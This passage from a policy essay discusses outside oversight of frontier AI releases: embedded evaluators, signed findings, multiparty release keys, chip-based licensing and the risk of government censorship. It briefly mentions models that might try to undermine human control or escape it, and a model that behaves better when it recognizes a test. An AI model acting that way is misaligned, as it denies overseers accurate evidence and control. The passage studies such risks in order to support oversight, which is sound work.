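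Gyges is right that outside evaluators lack the authority of bank examiners, who have legal powers and don't need an invitation. Its complaint about social ties is also fair, but the problem is hard to fix soon because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of them know each other. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. An evaluator chosen for that purpose would probably not have published a disagreement about a warning threshold.

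### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organizations. Their assignments and limits differ:

| Evaluator | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
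| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | It can't publish results about models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They may explain publicly how the conditions limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in December. Transluce takes no payment for it. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

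Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot program much more restrictive, and Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the program does not meet Altman's commitment.

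None of the evaluators at either company appears to have a veto over releases. Transluce comes closest, through an indirect route at OpenAI. It will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee can delay a major release, so Transluce could persuade it to do so if it finds serious problems. Transluce's first report may come too late to affect a release, because it will cover a pilot rather than a pending launch.

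Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic has also promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

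Evaluators could sign their findings together with the hash of the manifest they tested, so that readers could tell whether the findings still applied after an update. This would take little effort and would not need to wait for standards.

### Safety cases that several parties can check

A signed finding is more useful if the company, the evaluator and a regulator can all verify the claims behind it. These claims are often part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

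A scheme for checking one could work like this:

1. The company publishes the hash of the exact version it is about to test.
2. The tests run on protected hardware, which signs a record of the version's hash, every question and every answer.
3. An evaluator confirms that the record is complete and that the hash matches the release approval.
4. The company deposits a copy of the model with a third party, which releases it on an agreed date so that others can repeat the tests.

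The last step is the most awkward because the company has to trust one more organization with its weights. The company could agree to open the deposit only after publicly available models had become as capable, when keeping the weights secret would matter less.

Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the deposit. They let a company prove that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer, without showing anyone the weights. But the proofs are slow to generate. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, a test with 10,000 questions would take about 104 days on one machine, and frontier models are much larger.

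*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much an audit relies on the company's word. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

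They also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. This fits well with signed approvals that expire. If an approval listed "the biological weapons filter is on" as a condition, a server could stop serving the model whenever the filter was off.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature because AI companies don't yet make structured safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on a test for this only because training taught it to do well on that test.

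Her objection applies to some parts of a safety case more than others:

| Claim | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators tested the version that customers use | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| The model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests | Yes, from a complete record of the test |
| Those 100 requests resemble what attackers will try | Only experts can judge this |
| The model did not behave better because it recognized a test | Not reliably |

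Cryptography can settle the first two claims, but a mistaken decision to release a dangerous model would more likely come from an error in the last two. The easier checks are still worth having, because without them experts might spend weeks arguing over test results from a version that nobody uses.

### How an outside signature would work

If a company wants an outside co-signer, the enforcement point has to count company and outside signatures separately and require enough of each. Adding an evaluator as a sixth key holder to a 3-of-5 rule would achieve little, because any three of the company's five key holders could still approve a release.

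The drawback is a higher chance that the required signatures can't be collected. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of threshold rules, that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder and that each holder is unreachable 10% of the time.

| Required in addition to three of five insiders | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that signing is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.12% | 0.86% |
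| One particular outsider | 0.006% | 11% |
| Either of two outsiders | 0.011% | 1.8% |
| Both of two outsiders | 0.0003% | 20% |

Accepting a signature from either of two outside evaluators gives most of the security with few of the delays, but it also lets the company take its model to the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to keep companies from shopping for favorable auditors. A company could also pick the evaluator at random for each release, or let either evaluator block a release by signing a refusal.

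The meaning of a signature matters as much as who gives it. An evaluator might reasonably sign "we tested this version and found the following" but not "this model is safe to release". Signing the second statement would make the evaluator partly responsible, perhaps legally, for what happens after release. The company's staff may also talk less freely to an evaluator who can cancel their launch.

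Banerjee and Aarne want an independent check of deployed weights. This would be a modest version of co-signing, since the company would still decide whether the model is safe. An evaluator could do it today without settling any hard question about risk, which makes it a good place to start.

### Government power to block training

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much stronger measure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower overall pace for frontier development. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

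*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, describes a proposal for government agencies, or testers they license, to examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The government could then block a release or even an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, so that officials can't decide arbitrarily or in secret. Parekh calls the result close to a "license to train". An essay that OpenAI's leaders published the same day also favored limits but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

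Amodei's plan would cover training and internal use. A rule that starts at public launch comes too late for either. Stopping a training run is also easier than withdrawing a popular product.

A government doesn't need a cryptographic key to control the release of AI models. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs may go on sale without holding a key to any factory. Drug companies obey because they are large, easy to find and afraid of the penalties. The same is true of the few companies that train frontier models, so a legal order would probably stop most of them from releasing a model.

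A key would matter when a company breaks the law secretly, or when a release is so harmful that punishment afterwards is not enough. To detect secret training runs, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a hash of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared training run each hash came from. A hash that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden run.

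### Licensing through chips

Weights are easy to copy, but few companies can make the chips that run frontier models, so several researchers have proposed putting the control in the chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggest that chips could require an operating license, which an authority would renew only if the owner followed the rules.

In 2024, James Petrie worked out a simple version called offline licensing. Each license is a signed message that allows one specific chip to do a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts its own calculations, and stops or slows down when it reaches the limit, without needing an internet connection.

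Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ calculations per second and each license covers 10²¹. Each license then lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days of continuous use. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, would use up 100,000 licenses. An authority would notice if an unknown buyer asked for that many.

The license controls how much a chip computes but not which model it runs. For the license to control release, the chip would also have to check that the model has been approved.

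*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a later design that could in principle do this. The design puts a second processor in the same tamper-resistant enclosure as the AI chip to check the chip's work against a set of rules. The owners of the rules can update them, and could add one that allows only models with the required signatures.

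No AI chip on general sale appears to work this way. The US government requires export licenses for some chips, but these are legal permits to ship them, and the chips don't check for them. Even if manufacturers began adding the feature now, chips without it would remain in data centers for years. A chip's owner also has physical access to it and can spend as long as they like attacking it, which is the kind of threat that commercial chip makers currently exclude from their threat models.

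Offline licensing looks more practical than having a chip check which model it is running, because counting is simpler than recognizing a model. Anyone could evade a list of banned models by changing the weights slightly to get a new hash, so such a list would be nearly useless. A list of approved models would block every student's experiment unless small models were exempt.

### The comparison with nuclear weapon locks

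People who want an outside key sometimes point to permissive action links, the coded locks inside US nuclear weapons. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe, where small numbers of American guards shared bases with allied forces. Soldiers who have such a weapon can't arm it without a code from a higher authority. A release key is supposed to work the same way, so that the people with physical control of the model still need someone else's permission to release it.

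The comparison fails for weights in an important way, because a readable copy of a model's weights has no lock and is easy to duplicate. Designers put a nuclear weapon's lock deep inside it, so a thief would have to rebuild much of the weapon to get around the lock, and would still have only one weapon. Someone who gets a readable copy of the weights can make a thousand more the same day. The United States can count its roughly 3,700 nuclear warheads, but no company can be sure how many copies of a leaked file exist.

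Encryption protects a model's weights only until the decrypted weights leak from any one machine. After that, encrypting the other copies is pointless, whereas unlocking one weapon leaves the others locked.

Chips are a better match because they are physical objects that are hard to make and can't be copied like files. But there are millions of them, they run all day, and their owners replace them every few years, whereas a nuclear weapon stays locked in storage for almost its whole life. Locks on chips would have to open far more often, giving the people who manage them many more chances to make mistakes.

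People may disable or reject such a lock if they fear it will keep them from acting in time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Britain did not use such codes on its missile submarines, because an attack might kill everyone who could send them.

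An AI company under pressure to launch might be tempted to do the same by using a standing approval, the equivalent of a code of eight zeros. It would have much less justification, because the old model usually keeps working while the new one awaits approval.

### Censorship and concentrated power

A government with the power to block dangerous models might also use it to block models whose output it dislikes. Since August 2023, for example, China has required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register them, and has required generated content to uphold "core socialist values". In practice, a company can't launch such a chatbot without the regulator's consent.

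Democratic governments could also misuse a role in release. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order covers only the government's own purchases. If an administration held a key needed for every release, it could apply its preferences to the chatbots everyone uses, possibly without a written order, by letting a company know what would speed up its approval.

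Supporters can reply that a law could limit the reasons for refusal to a short list of dangers, require officials to publish their reasons, and let companies appeal to a court. Amodei's call for a defined process is a version of this. The enforcement point could help a little by requiring every refusal to be signed and give a reason, so that officials couldn't block a release by never replying. These protections would work about as well as the country's courts do, and they would be weakest under the governments that most need restraining.

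A co-signer can block a new model but can't disable the ones people already use. If models needed a government to keep renewing their licenses, that government could refuse and shut off the models used by a company, a newspaper's researchers or a rival state's hospitals. This is a strong reason to limit outside parties to co-signing unless the danger becomes much clearer than it is today.

Without an outside key, the release decision rests with a few executives, who could misuse it. An outsider is the only signer a chief executive can't promote or dismiss. Splitting the outside role among several bodies would reduce the risk of misuse by either executives or outsiders. For example, a release might need signatures from any two of three bodies: a government agency, a nonprofit evaluator and an auditor that the company didn't choose. No single body could then block or approve a model.

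### Delay and new targets

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the AI rules that some members of the new US Congress want "heavy-handed". Londono argues for light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, and notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

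Delay would be a problem if outsiders had to approve every change. OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night could not have waited until Monday for an agency's approval. But outside signatures could be required only for new models and major upgrades, which already take months to train and test. If evaluators work inside the company during those months, they can do most of their review before the company asks for a signature.

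A deadline would help, but somebody has to decide what happens when it passes. An understaffed agency would let models through unreviewed if silence counted as approval, and would hold up releases if silence counted as refusal. Silence should probably count as refusal only for the few models that cross a danger threshold, and the companies that build those models could pay for enough reviewers.

Attackers can also gain access through outsiders. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near misses.

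*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of letting outsiders examine models, ranging from theft of the model to accounts that stay open after the evaluation ends. It treats these risks as reasons to design access well, for instance by giving evaluators only what a particular test needs and only for a limited time. Google supported the work, and developers have an interest in emphasizing such risks, but the workshops behind it also included evaluators.

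Most of these risks come from access to the model, which evaluators need whether or not they sign anything. A co-signing key adds little risk of its own, because a thief would still need the company's own approvers to sign. Sabotage is a bigger worry, because an attacker who destroyed the key could stop all releases until the company replaced it, unless there were a spare outside signer.

A key that can stop models from running is a far more attractive target for attackers. In August 2025, NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber Jr., wrote that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, because foreign customers won't want chips that Washington can turn off. But the security argument still holds, because if one authority could disable every AI chip in a country, an enemy would need to break into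 only one place to do the same.

### Models outside the scheme

Developers of open models can seek an outside signature before they upload the weights, and a law could require them to. Once the weights are uploaded, the signature has no further effect, and it doesn't cover versions that other people fine-tune. Extending the rule to those versions would mean checking what millions of people run on their own computers, a heavy burden for a rule that a determined person could still evade.

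An outside signature before the upload might matter more for open models than for others, because it is the last chance to refuse release. It would also be harder to give, since the evaluator would have to judge both the model and anything people could later turn it into. Small developers and universities could rarely afford such a review, so an exemption for less capable models would be essential.

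Foreign developers are harder to regulate. A country can ban the sale of unapproved foreign models to its citizens, and the EU's rules already apply to any company that offers its models there. But a country can't stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model or a foreign government from using one. If careful countries held back their own models for long, others might overtake them.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough without an international agreement. Amodei, by contrast, seems to think that the right choices at home could achieve most of that reduction in risk.

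Their disagreement is about slowing down AI as a whole, and requiring an outside signature needn't cause nearly that much delay. If it added two weeks to the release of a model that took six months to build, a rival would gain two weeks at most, and less if the company kept working on its next model in the meantime. A refusal could set the company back further, because it would have to fix or abandon the model while its foreign competitors released theirs. The pressure on the outsider to sign would be about as strong as any that a chief executive could apply.
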